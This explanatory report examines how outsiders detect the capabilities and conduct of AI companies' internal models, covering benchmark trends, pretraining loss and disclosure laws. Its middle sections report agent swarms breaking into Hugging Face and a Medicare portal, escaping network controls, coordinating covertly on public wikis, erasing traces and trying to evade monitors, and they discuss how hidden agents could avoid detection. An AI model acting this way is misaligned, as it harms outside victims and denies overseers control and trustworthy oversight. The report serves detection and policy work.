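Locating the bend takes several models from after it, and at first there are only one or two, so the result can be unstable. In Anthropic's April figures, the new pace was 1.86 times the old if the bend was placed at Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times, or about 67 points a year, if it was placed one model later, at Opus 4.6. At that faster pace, five points is less than a month of progress. The placement of the bend affected the result more than almost anything an outsider could learn by testing the models more carefully.

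Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that by the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. On 26 October, Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its share sale that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. If a company with all the internal scores can miss an acceleration in its own progress, outsiders who get the scores months later have little chance of noticing it in time.

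Even people looking at the same internal data can disagree. Under its safety policy, Anthropic reaches a threshold for AI research automation if AI helps to double the pace of progress. The company's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold, although Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking they hadn't. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. An outsider can't extrapolate from models that the company has only forecast, and Anthropic redacted the forecasts that METR saw.

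Stix and colleagues argued in 2025 that outsiders could not extrapolate confidently to the uses and risks of internal models. This seems right about uses and risks, but it is a little too pessimistic about overall capability. A patient outsider can estimate capability to within several points if the company keeps publishing scores and doesn't change pace too suddenly.

### Feats by models nobody else can use

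Companies sometimes reveal an internal model's ability by announcing what it has done. In November 2026, work with an unreleased model gave mathematicians a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Outsiders can check a proof line by line without access to the model, so it is much better evidence than an executive's remark about how capable the next model is.

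The proof shows that, on the day of the announcement, some company had a system that could do at least this. It doesn't show how long the company had been able to do it, how many other problems the model had failed at, or how much people helped.

It also doesn't separate the model's ability from the computing power behind it. A company can run thousands of copies of a model on one problem for weeks. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that the companies run their AIs with something like 10,000 times the computing power available to ordinary users, so they could do far more even with the same model. If a public model given the same resources could have found the proof, the result is evidence about the computing budget and hardly any evidence about the release gap. Outsiders can test this in part by giving the best public model the same problem, but few can afford comparable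 computing power.

The bigger difficulty is that companies choose which results to announce. A company has good reason to announce that its model has proved a famous theorem, because this impresses customers, investors and potential recruits. It has much less reason to announce that a model has become good at deceiving its overseers or planning a biological attack. Mythos Preview is a partial exception. Anthropic publicised the model's dangerous ability to find software flaws, but it did so when it needed partners to help fix them. An outsider who keeps a list of announced results will therefore have a decent record of progress in mathematics but a poor record of hazards.

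A company's silence is hard to interpret. A month without an announcement might mean that the model has hit a limit, that the company is preparing a bigger claim, or that its best work is in training the next model and it doesn't want competitors to know.

### Measures from inside training

Companies have recently begun to publish a different kind of evidence, which comes from earlier in a model's life. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The pretraining loss measures how badly it does on text it has not seen:

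loss = average of −ln(*p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. People often convert the loss into perplexity, which is e^loss, and lower is better for both. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options.

Pretraining loss is useful as an outside indicator because it falls smoothly as models improve, doesn't require anyone to write harder exam questions, and is available before the company has turned the model into a product. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, measured on its own code, which the models had not seen in training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated from these data that loss had fallen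 about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

That number is striking, partly because it goes against what standard scaling laws would suggest. Scaling laws are observed relationships between a model's loss and its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. Under these laws, each further tenfold increase in computing power should reduce the loss by less than the one before. A faster fall suggests that OpenAI has found better methods or better data, or has increased its computing power unusually fast.

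The sevenfold figure doesn't conflict with the 1.9 for Anthropic, because the two measure different quantities at different companies. Nobody has a dependable formula for converting a drop in loss into points on the capabilities index, let alone into skill at breaking into computers. Loss also describes the model before reinforcement learning, the later training stage that uses rewards, and much of what makes a model dangerous as an agent may come from that stage.

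Outsiders can't repeat the measurement either, because they have neither the models nor OpenAI's private code. As AI systems write more of a company's code, the code may also become easier for a similar AI system to predict, which would lower the loss somewhat even without a better model.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the company's own figures on this measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that using it as a basis for limits on AI development would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The first objection applies however people use the number, but the other two apply mostly when it is a target, since a company has little reason to distort a figure that triggers no rules. For an outside scanner, imperfect records from two companies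 are still clearly better than none, though the figures are comparable only if both companies test on the same text.

Anthropic has also proposed measures of how a company works. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents' actions, and how it divides its computing power. None of these is a capability score, but the share of research done by AI could show a change in pace before any benchmark does, because a company would hand over the work before it saw the resulting models.

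Published productivity figures are hard to turn into forecasts because estimates differ on how much a productivity gain speeds up progress. In an informal Slack poll, 130 Anthropic staff estimated that Mythos Preview raised their productivity about fourfold. Anthropic thought that doubling the pace of progress would take a gain of about fortyfold, while Greenblatt estimated that a real fourfold gain would raise the pace to 1.75 times its current rate. A published productivity figure is therefore compatible with almost no acceleration or with a great deal.

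Outsiders can track the price of computing power without help from the companies. Todd suggests that prices might be rising as they would if algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips, since each chip could then do more valuable work. But higher demand from ordinary customers would also raise prices, so rising prices are at best a reason to look harder at the other evidence.

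### Will the gap widen?

Stix and colleagues expect competition to widen the gap between internal and public models. AI researchers are among the scarcest and most valuable workers an AI company has. A company that automates their work can pull further ahead, then use that lead to automate more. On this view, selling access to the best model distracts from the race and may help rivals, so companies would gradually stop doing it.

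Patel focuses more on the trouble and expense of a release. The company has to build filters against misuse, design a user interface, arrange secure hosting with cloud partners and deal with lawyers and the press. It also has to train the model for tasks that customers want but its own researchers don't need, such as designing slides. All this takes time away from building the next model. Patel also expects releases to become unpopular as each new model threatens another group of workers, while internal use would not provoke that reaction. Releasing is also less attractive to a company that believes it will earn far more by reaching superintelligence first.

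Part of this would follow even if the delay between internal use and release stayed fixed. Patel also predicts that the delay will grow, but the record so far is mixed. OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for longer before its 2023 launch than Anthropic had Mythos Preview before either announcing it or the arrival of Fable 5. OpenAI's July model, which has no planned release, fits Patel's prediction better.

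Companies also have strong commercial reasons to keep releasing models. Training runs and chips are expensive, and sales to customers cover much of the cost. A company that is selling shares to the public, as Anthropic is, has to persuade investors that its revenue will grow. A model that earns nothing for a year while a competitor sells something similar is hard to justify to them, even if it is doing useful research.

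Competition may limit the gap in another way. Customers compare a company's public model with its rivals' public models, so a company can hold back only about as much as its lead without losing business. If its best internal model is five points ahead of anything a rival sells, it can offer a model four points worse and still have the best product on the market. If the lead is one point, it has to release nearly everything. By this reasoning, outsiders should expect the largest hidden gap at whichever company is furthest ahead. Competition would stop limiting the gap if the leading companies all held back at once, because customers would have nothing better to switch to and no easy way to tell that better models existed.

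## What have outsiders detected from traces left on the internet?

Test scores indicate an internal model's capabilities. In the summer of 2026, outsiders also got evidence of how some internal models had behaved, because OpenAI's agents had left records on other people's servers. A victim found the first of these records, and volunteers then searched for more.

### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, apparently looking for ways to cheat on the hacking test they were taking. Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring caught the intrusion within days. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published later that week, on 16 July, attributes the whole intrusion to an autonomous agent system. Staff used an open-weight model to work through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct the timeline and list the credentials the agents had touched, but they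 couldn't tell which model was responsible for the intrusion. They wrongly suggested that it was either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had broken or an open-weight model with no restrictions. Hugging Face knows as much about AI models as almost any victim could, yet it did not raise the possibility that the agents had escaped from an AI company's own test.

OpenAI published its internal dates in a technical report in late August. The table combines them with the public announcements and counts days from 11 July, when the compromise of Hugging Face's systems began.

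| Date in 2026 | Who learned what | Days from the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May (approx.) | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | −46 |
| 27 June | OpenAI responders trace a security alert to the hacking test and advise that it need not stop | −14 |
| 5 July | OpenAI responders find that agents have taken over an internal server, and shut it down; testing resumes two days later | −6 |
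| 13–15 July (approx.) | Hugging Face detects the intrusion | 2 to 4 |
| 16 July | The public learns of an attack by unidentified agents | 5 |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems | 8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face and tells the company | 9 |
| 21 July | The public learns that OpenAI's models were responsible | 10 |
| 28 July | The public learns that one of the models was an internal prototype, never meant for release | 17 |

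The public therefore took five days to learn of the attack and ten to learn its source. That is quick, mostly thanks to the victim.

An outsider who had known what the OpenAI team saw in late May would have had about 46 days' warning, but very little of that early activity was visible from outside. On 6 July OpenAI reported a software flaw to JFrog, the maker of the program that the agents had taken over, but software makers receive such reports all the time. The best outside clue was on Hugging Face itself, where agents from a separate OpenAI run had set up an unauthorised project on 26 May, but nobody seems to have realised what it was.

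Outside researchers could find a great deal once the victim, the dates and the culprit were known. *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, which outside researchers published on 25 September (Swarm traces), used public information to uncover many unreported agent behaviours, even though the agents had tried to remove their traces. *The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026), an analysis for the security group Cisco Talos, calls the year's OpenAI-linked swarm activity fully traceable through public records, which seems too strong. Much of the planning took place on a message board inside OpenAI that about 1,200 agents used, and even the investigators whom OpenAI let in lacked records of a small part of the activity, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Reconstructing a known attack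 is also much easier than discovering one.

### A dormant wiki

DseWiki is a little-used German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives the main dates. Agents started posting lists of links there on 24 May. On 2 June a moderator noticed the pages and began deleting them as spam. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, mostly to share answers to timed research tasks. They noticed the deletions and made backup copies. Activity stopped on 22 June, except for a short burst on 1 and 2 July.

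The moderator saw the odd posts on an old wiki nine days after they first appeared, but had no particular reason to connect them with an AI company's training runs, and nobody made that connection for almost three more months.

Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, the trader turned AI researcher Cormac Slade Byrd, and their Nightingale colleagues made the connection without a tip-off. After the Hugging Face attack, they wondered whether other agents had left marks on the internet. A developer might let its agents read the web while trying to stop them from writing to it, so the researchers looked for sites where that restriction would fail. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, to list types of software with this weakness and then name examples of each. The program behind a family of old wikis came second on its list of wiki programs.

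In late August this led them to DseWiki. They published their findings on 4 September in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which counts about 18,000 posts by agents. The search needed only a few people, a publicly downloadable model and public web pages, so somebody could have done it in June.

Seetharaman and Satter give the evidence for who ran the agents in *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, the Reuters story that accompanied the findings. The accounts worked at superhuman speed and focused on the kind of technical questions AI companies use to train and test models. About half had names suggesting a link with OpenAI. Server logs linked much of the activity to Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and recorded repeated visits by OpenAI employees.

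Each of these clues is weak on its own. Anyone can put "OpenAI" in a username, and many companies rent Microsoft's servers. The employees' visits are stronger evidence because they came before the findings were public, when few people had a reason to look at a dormant German wiki. OpenAI later acknowledged the case, which settled the question.

It is less clear when OpenAI found out. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that officials had learned of it "weeks ago", which could mean August. The Nightingale researchers think employees knew earlier. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports their finding that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. If those visitors shut the agents down on 22 June, somebody at the company knew 74 days before the public did. But the activity may have stopped because a training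 run ended on schedule, and the July burst suggests that nobody had blocked the site for every agent. Both accounts could be right if staff stopped a run in June but did not tell senior people until much later.

OpenAI at first said that it could not respond properly to a report it had not seen. It also denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, as some of Reuters' sources had suggested. After publication, it described the episode as misalignment similar to cases it had already disclosed, but did not say when it had learned of the episode. Gizmodo quoted OpenAI as also saying it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents. Nolan reports that the European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when, so a regulator may have known before the public.

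The detection lag for DseWiki was 103 days from the first posts to publication, compared with 10 days to learn the source of the Hugging Face attack. The difference probably has a lot to do with the victims' resources, since Hugging Face had a security team, automated monitoring and forensic specialists, while DseWiki had a moderator who could delete pages.

Willison finds it baffling that OpenAI would try to hide something that was on public websites. But those pages had been public all summer and nobody had understood them, so a company could reasonably have expected them to go unnoticed for longer.

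### The search spreads

Other people found more sites within hours of the Nightingale report. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German AI researcher, gave the published data to an AI agent and told it to look for the same odd usernames and repeated phrases elsewhere. A volunteer group called Swarmchasers formed around this work and traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. Nightingale added 10 sites to its own report. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) gives another total. These counts probably overlap, so their sum would overstate the number of sites.

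Most of the finds were small. Between May and July, agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built. They also exchanged more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites about a task involving cancer statistics in Iowa. Another researcher, Kenneth DeGraff, found that agents had used other people's access keys to get public data from an FBI crime statistics service. The agents had also requested one news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times, and the university's public statistics page had recorded their queries, including someone's key.

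The links to OpenAI are much weaker for these sites than for DseWiki. Axios reports that volunteers could read the agents' posts but usually could not tell who was running the agents, and that much of the material had not been independently confirmed. Similar names and phrases do suggest the same swarm. But anyone could have copied the style as a joke after 4 September, so edits dated before the report are better evidence than later ones.

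Searching for known phrases also finds more traces of the kind people have already found. It might find every site that one OpenAI swarm used and miss another company's agents entirely, because they would behave differently. So the volunteers' failure to find a Google or Meta swarm is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

### Break-ins that only the companies found

On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Services Australia, the agency responsible, did not know about the break-in until OpenAI told it, and no volunteer had found the case either.

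Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of billions of agent runs. The company emailed the agency 29 days later, on 10 September, using an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. The story was public by 24 September, and ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the prime minister complained OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach.

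The total lag was about 97 days, 83 of them before OpenAI contacted the agency. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. If the agent had taken something criminals could use, the agency would have gone nearly three months without knowing it needed to respond.

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic announced similar cases in which models it was testing had hacked into three outside organisations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the intrusions happened earlier in the year and had gone undetected. Anthropic found them by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, according to *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026).

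| Case | Who brought it to light | Link to a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The victim | OpenAI confirmed it |
| DseWiki | Outside searchers | OpenAI acknowledged it |
| Chemistry wiki and text-sharing sites | Outside searchers | Similar behaviour; no company had confirmed it by 9 September |
| FBI crime statistics | An outside searcher | Similar behaviour; no company had confirmed it by 9 September |
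| Medicare portal | OpenAI, from its own records | OpenAI confirmed it |
| Three unnamed organisations | Anthropic, from its own records | Anthropic confirmed it |

The four break-ins in the last two rows are a small but useful test of outside detection. Outsiders apparently missed all of them, though they were more serious than most of what the volunteers found. The misses make sense because a server break-in leaves its traces in private logs, whereas anyone can read a page that an agent posts on a wiki.

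### Tens of thousands of incidents

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing such cases, along with six reports of concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) note in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing an internal process for reporting safety problems.

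Ten days later, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios story based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents from recent months. An "incident" here meant any case in which a frontier model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, a much broader category than attacks like the one on Hugging Face. Examples range from hijacking a website to trying to get around a monitor, and failed attempts are included. Some incidents come from tests in which the company was trying to make the model misbehave, and most are not known to have caused any harm outside the companies.

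Totals of this size are not surprising when companies run so many tests. Mills cites the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one experiment. At that rate, about 670,000 runs would produce 10,000 attempts, and Mills's sources say companies conduct hundreds of thousands of runs or more. But Anthropic designed the task in that experiment to be impossible without escaping, so the rate in ordinary work should be lower.

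The six reports and the tens of thousands of incidents are compatible because they are counted in different units. The Hugging Face attack, for example, is one incident when counted by main victim, roughly 700 by participating agent, and more than 17,000 by recorded event.

Mills's story is still worrying. According to the sources, many of the episodes had not become public, some had happened in the real world, and the total could grow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company's review had been slower than it would have liked. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards, which a company would be unlikely to do over a few thousand harmless test failures.

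### What a search cannot find

Outsiders can find activity only if it got beyond the company's systems and left a record where they can search, and only if that record survives until somebody recognises it. DseWiki met all these conditions, partly by luck.

Searching the internet cannot reveal activity that stays inside a company, however skilled the searcher. The message board that OpenAI's agents used in May was on the company's own servers, and the server takeover that its staff found on 5 July also happened there, so outsiders could not have found either this way. Nor could they find sabotage of a successor model or a quiet rogue deployment.

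Records also disappear. The DseWiki moderator was deleting the evidence for sensible reasons, and a more thorough clean-up might have left nothing to find. Text-sharing sites often delete old posts automatically. Agents can also delete records deliberately, as some in the Hugging Face attack tried to do.

The biggest problem in the future will probably be tracing messages to their source. The wiki agents made this easy by giving themselves names like "OAIResearchMar26". But some of them used Tor, which conceals where internet traffic comes from. If they had all done so and chosen ordinary usernames, the researchers might have found the messages without being able to connect them to any company. Publicity may make this worse, because developers could respond by training their models not to leave such messages, and a model could learn from that training to leave less obvious ones.

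The cases outsiders find are therefore likely to involve agents that were careless or had no reason to hide. A misaligned model that planned to avoid detection would be more dangerous and much less likely to be found.

### Estimating the number of cases

Gizmodo's *Another Rogue OpenAI Agent Swarm Went Undisclosed* ran under a headline admitting that nobody has any idea how many more swarms are out there. The difficulty is easy to put in symbols. If *N* is the true number of cases that reached outside systems, and *p* is the chance that outsiders find any one of them, then on average

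cases found = *N* × *p*

Suppose searchers have found 15 sites. The true number, *N*, is about 30 if they find half of all sites, but about 1,500 if they find one in a hundred. The fraction found, *p*, can't be calculated from the searches alone, so they show only that *N* is at least 15.

Ecologists have a way around this when they count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. With two search teams, the estimate would be

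*N* ≈ (found by team A × found by team B) ÷ found by both

If one team found 12 sites, the other found 10 and 8 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 15. If only 2 were on both lists, it would be 60. But the method only works if the two searches are independent. Swarmchasers started from Nightingale's data and was looking for new sites, so the overlap between their lists is of little use for estimating the total. Even independent searches would miss any case that left no traces.

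Outsiders could estimate *p* better from a company's own records. If OpenAI published a list of 200 outside sites that its agents had used without permission, and volunteers had already found 10 of them, outsiders would know they were catching about 5%. They could then make a rough guess about companies that had not checked their records, though it might be poor because another company's agents might be better or worse at hiding.

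Rates are just as hard to estimate. Anthropic found three break-ins in 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000. That rate is almost useless for estimating the number of break-ins in a billion OpenAI runs (it would give more than 21,000), because the runs differ in what the agents had to do and which systems they could reach. Anthropic's review may also have missed some cases. For most companies, outsiders can't even attempt to calculate a rate, because only the developer knows how many runs there were.

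The timing of discoveries is misleading too. Most of the activity dated from May to July, but new cases came out almost daily in September 2026 because people were searching more, which gave the impression of a sudden wave of activity.

### Making searches more reliable

The simplest improvement would be for developers to attach a signed label to every web request their agents make, so that a website's owner could see which company was responsible. Willison thinks the agents' traffic in the wiki case passed through a server that OpenAI controlled. A label added there would have marked much of the activity as OpenAI's on the first day. Labelling would not have helped Hugging Face, because the agents in that case had got around their developer's network controls and would have escaped the labelling as well.

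Labels would also have disadvantages for the developer, because some websites would block labelled agents and rivals might learn what the company was working on. A coded label readable only by the developer and a regulator would keep that information from rivals, but it would make it harder for a website's owner to complain to the right company. Even so, if most legitimate agents carried labels, unlabelled traffic that behaved like an agent would stand out more.

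Sharing logs would help outsiders detect agents that carry no label. Vanderbilt's log was useful only because the university happened to publish it, and most websites keep theirs private. An agent that makes five odd edits on each of a hundred sites looks like a minor nuisance to each owner, but somebody with all hundred logs would see a pattern. Large hosting companies are probably best placed to compare logs, since they already see traffic to many sites and the owner of a dormant wiki has no time for it.

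Detection also depends on how long sites keep their logs. The Nightingale researchers found DseWiki in late August, after its last burst of agent activity on 2 July. If the site had kept its logs for only 30 days, the evidence of Microsoft's servers would have been gone. Keeping logs longer and sharing them raises privacy concerns because they record human visitors too, and they can expose secrets, such as the access key in Vanderbilt's log. Vetted researchers could search the logs under supervision, so nobody would have to publish them.

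Finally, outsiders need a better public register of incidents, because the existing ones recorded the wiki case badly. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026), a machine-written entry, dates the start of the activity to May 2023. A second entry, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), dates it to spring 2024. A third OECD entry combines the wiki case with the attack on Hugging Face. Anyone counting these entries would find three incidents, and calculating the detection lag from the first would give more than three years instead of 103 days. The *DSEWiki* page in the AI Incident Database, a separate register, has the right date, 24 May 2026, but like the OECD's monitor it relies on published reports.

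A more useful register would have one entry for each incident, with separate dates for when it happened, when the developer noticed, and when the victim and the public each found out. It would record who found the incident and how strongly the evidence links it to a company. Developers would state how many runs they had checked, so that outsiders could calculate rates. Details of a weakness could stay private until the victim had fixed it, which Services Australia needed time to do. Volunteers could fill in some of this from public traces, but only the developer could have made the first entry for the Medicare breach and Anthropic's three cases.

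## What must companies disclose about models they use only internally?

The public learned of the Medicare breach and Anthropic's three break-ins only after the companies searched their own logs and reported what they found. Laws in California and the European Union now require developers to report some information about their internal models, and a similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of these reports go to officials in confidence, so they help regulators much more than they help anyone else outside the company.

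### Three sets of rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025. The statute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, before it has a product to sell. Most duties concerning internal use fall on large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

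SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card, when it "deploys" a model, meaning that it makes the model available to a third party. OpenAI never meant to release its July prototype, so the prototype would never have needed a report. For internal use, a large developer must privately send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

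The public can read each large developer's safety framework, which must explain how the company manages the risks of internal use, secures unreleased weights, and reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Because the framework describes procedures, an outsider can learn from it how a company would assess a dangerous internal model, but not whether the company has one.

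Amendments to the bill removed risk assessments for internal models from the public disclosure requirements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis.

New York's law now follows California's closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same thresholds and requires the same three-monthly summaries, but it gives the regulator more power. A developer needs the regulator's agreement to use a different reporting schedule. It must also file a disclosure statement before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state, and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The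 Wiley alert adds that the regulator can write rules requiring further reporting or publication. This is probably the most useful difference for outside scanners, because the regulator could make companies publish more without a new law.

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses such a risk. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

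Under the Code, a developer gives the EU's AI Office a detailed report on a model before placing it on the market, as BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. Charnock and colleagues note that this report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The AI Office therefore learns about internal use only when the developer is about to place the model on the market.

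| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; most internal-use duties require revenue above $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What triggers a report | The calendar, for internal use; a release; a critical safety incident | The same | Placing a model on the market; a serious incident |
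| What it says about internal use | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk | The same | How the company has used the model, including on other models |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office |
| How fast | Summaries every three months; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Summaries every three months; incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies | Model report before sale; incidents within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
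| What the public sees | The safety framework; a report at release; yearly anonymised information on incidents | The same, with yearly reports from 2028 | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
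| Position in December 2026 | In force; first yearly report due from 1 January 2027 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | In force since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |

The penalties differ more than anything else in the table. A developer with $10 billion in revenue risks $1 million (0.01% of its revenue) for a violation in California and up to $300 million in the EU. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

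Other states are copying the American approach. Illinois has enacted a frontier AI law that also includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Would the incidents of 2026 have counted?

California and New York use the same definition of a critical safety incident. It covers theft of or tampering with model weights, and loss of control of a model, when either causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

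The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and presumably did far less than $1 billion of damage, so only the part about deception could apply. The agents got around OpenAI's network controls, and some tried to remove their traces. OpenAI was testing their hacking, not their willingness to deceive it, so the exception for tests might not apply. But a company's lawyers could reasonably dispute whether evading a network control is deception and whether the episode showed an increase in catastrophic risk. The case for having to report the Medicare breach is even weaker. The two laws may therefore not require companies to report either kind of event, although horizon scanners look for early signs like these.

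The EU's definition of an incident may be broader. OpenAI sent the European Commission an incident report about DseWiki, where the worst thing the agents did was fill an old website with their notes. However, the company may have reported it voluntarily.

OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August and emailed the Australian agency on 10 September. If the breach had been reportable in all three jurisdictions and New York's law had already been in force, a report counted from 12 August would have been due on 15 August in New York, 17 August under the EU's five-day rule and 27 August in California. New York's deadline would have brought the report forward by 26 days, but none of the deadlines would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI knew of the breach.

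These reports would also have gone to state officials rather than the victim. California's officials may pass an incident report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, and New York's may pass one to other government bodies, but neither law requires anyone to tell the victim. The public has to wait for the yearly report, which contains only anonymised and aggregated information. An incident reported in February 2027 may first appear in public as part of a total in January 2028.

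Members of the public, as well as developers, can submit confidential reports of critical safety incidents through the portal on Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The volunteers who found the wiki posts could have used the portal, but the state is only required to review reports from developers.

*The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation should follow or what evidence the company must keep. If a company deletes its logs after a month, the regulator can receive a report on time and still have no way to find out what happened.

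### How internal models can slip through

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared the three regimes and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Congress. They argue that all four are based on product regulation's assumption that a company finishes developing a product, then sells it, and only then exposes people to its risks.

The federal bill shows the problem most clearly because officials could enforce it only once a developer released a system to outsiders. Until then, a company could use a model of any capability in-house for as long as it liked. The EU's model report has a similar weakness because it is due when a model goes on the market. Kwon and Casper do find a way for the EU's Act to reach internal systems, since it also covers those that a company puts into service for its own use and exempts only systems built and used solely for scientific research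 and development. But nobody has tested where that boundary lies. One of the Act's recitals (explanatory notes that guide its interpretation) suggests leaving out models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service. A model that writes most of the code for the next product seems essential to it, but a developer could call that work research.

California and New York avoid this problem by explicitly mentioning internal use. But neither defines "extensively", which matters when a few researchers can run thousands of agents.

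Disclosure is also difficult because internal models keep changing. A public model comes in numbered versions because customers need it to behave consistently, while an internal one may get new training, tools and permissions every week. Neither state law specifies which changes require a new disclosure between the summaries due every three months. The EU requires a new assessment after a material change, but the developer decides what is material. Staff first used Mythos Preview 42 days before its announcement, and that whole period could have fallen between two summaries. In three months at Anthropic's recent pace, its best model could also improve by more than the average release gap.

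The last problem Kwon and Casper raise is that a regulator has to know an internal system exists before it can ask sensible questions about it, but it depends on the developer for that knowledge. New York's registration rule identifies the companies but not their models, and both states receive summaries of risk assessments without the underlying test results. By contrast, nuclear regulators have inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit their trial plans before testing begins. The drug comparison is a little unfair to AI regulators, since a clinical trial has a clear starting date and internal use of a model often begins gradually. The nuclear comparison fits better because a plant, like a model, changes while it is running.

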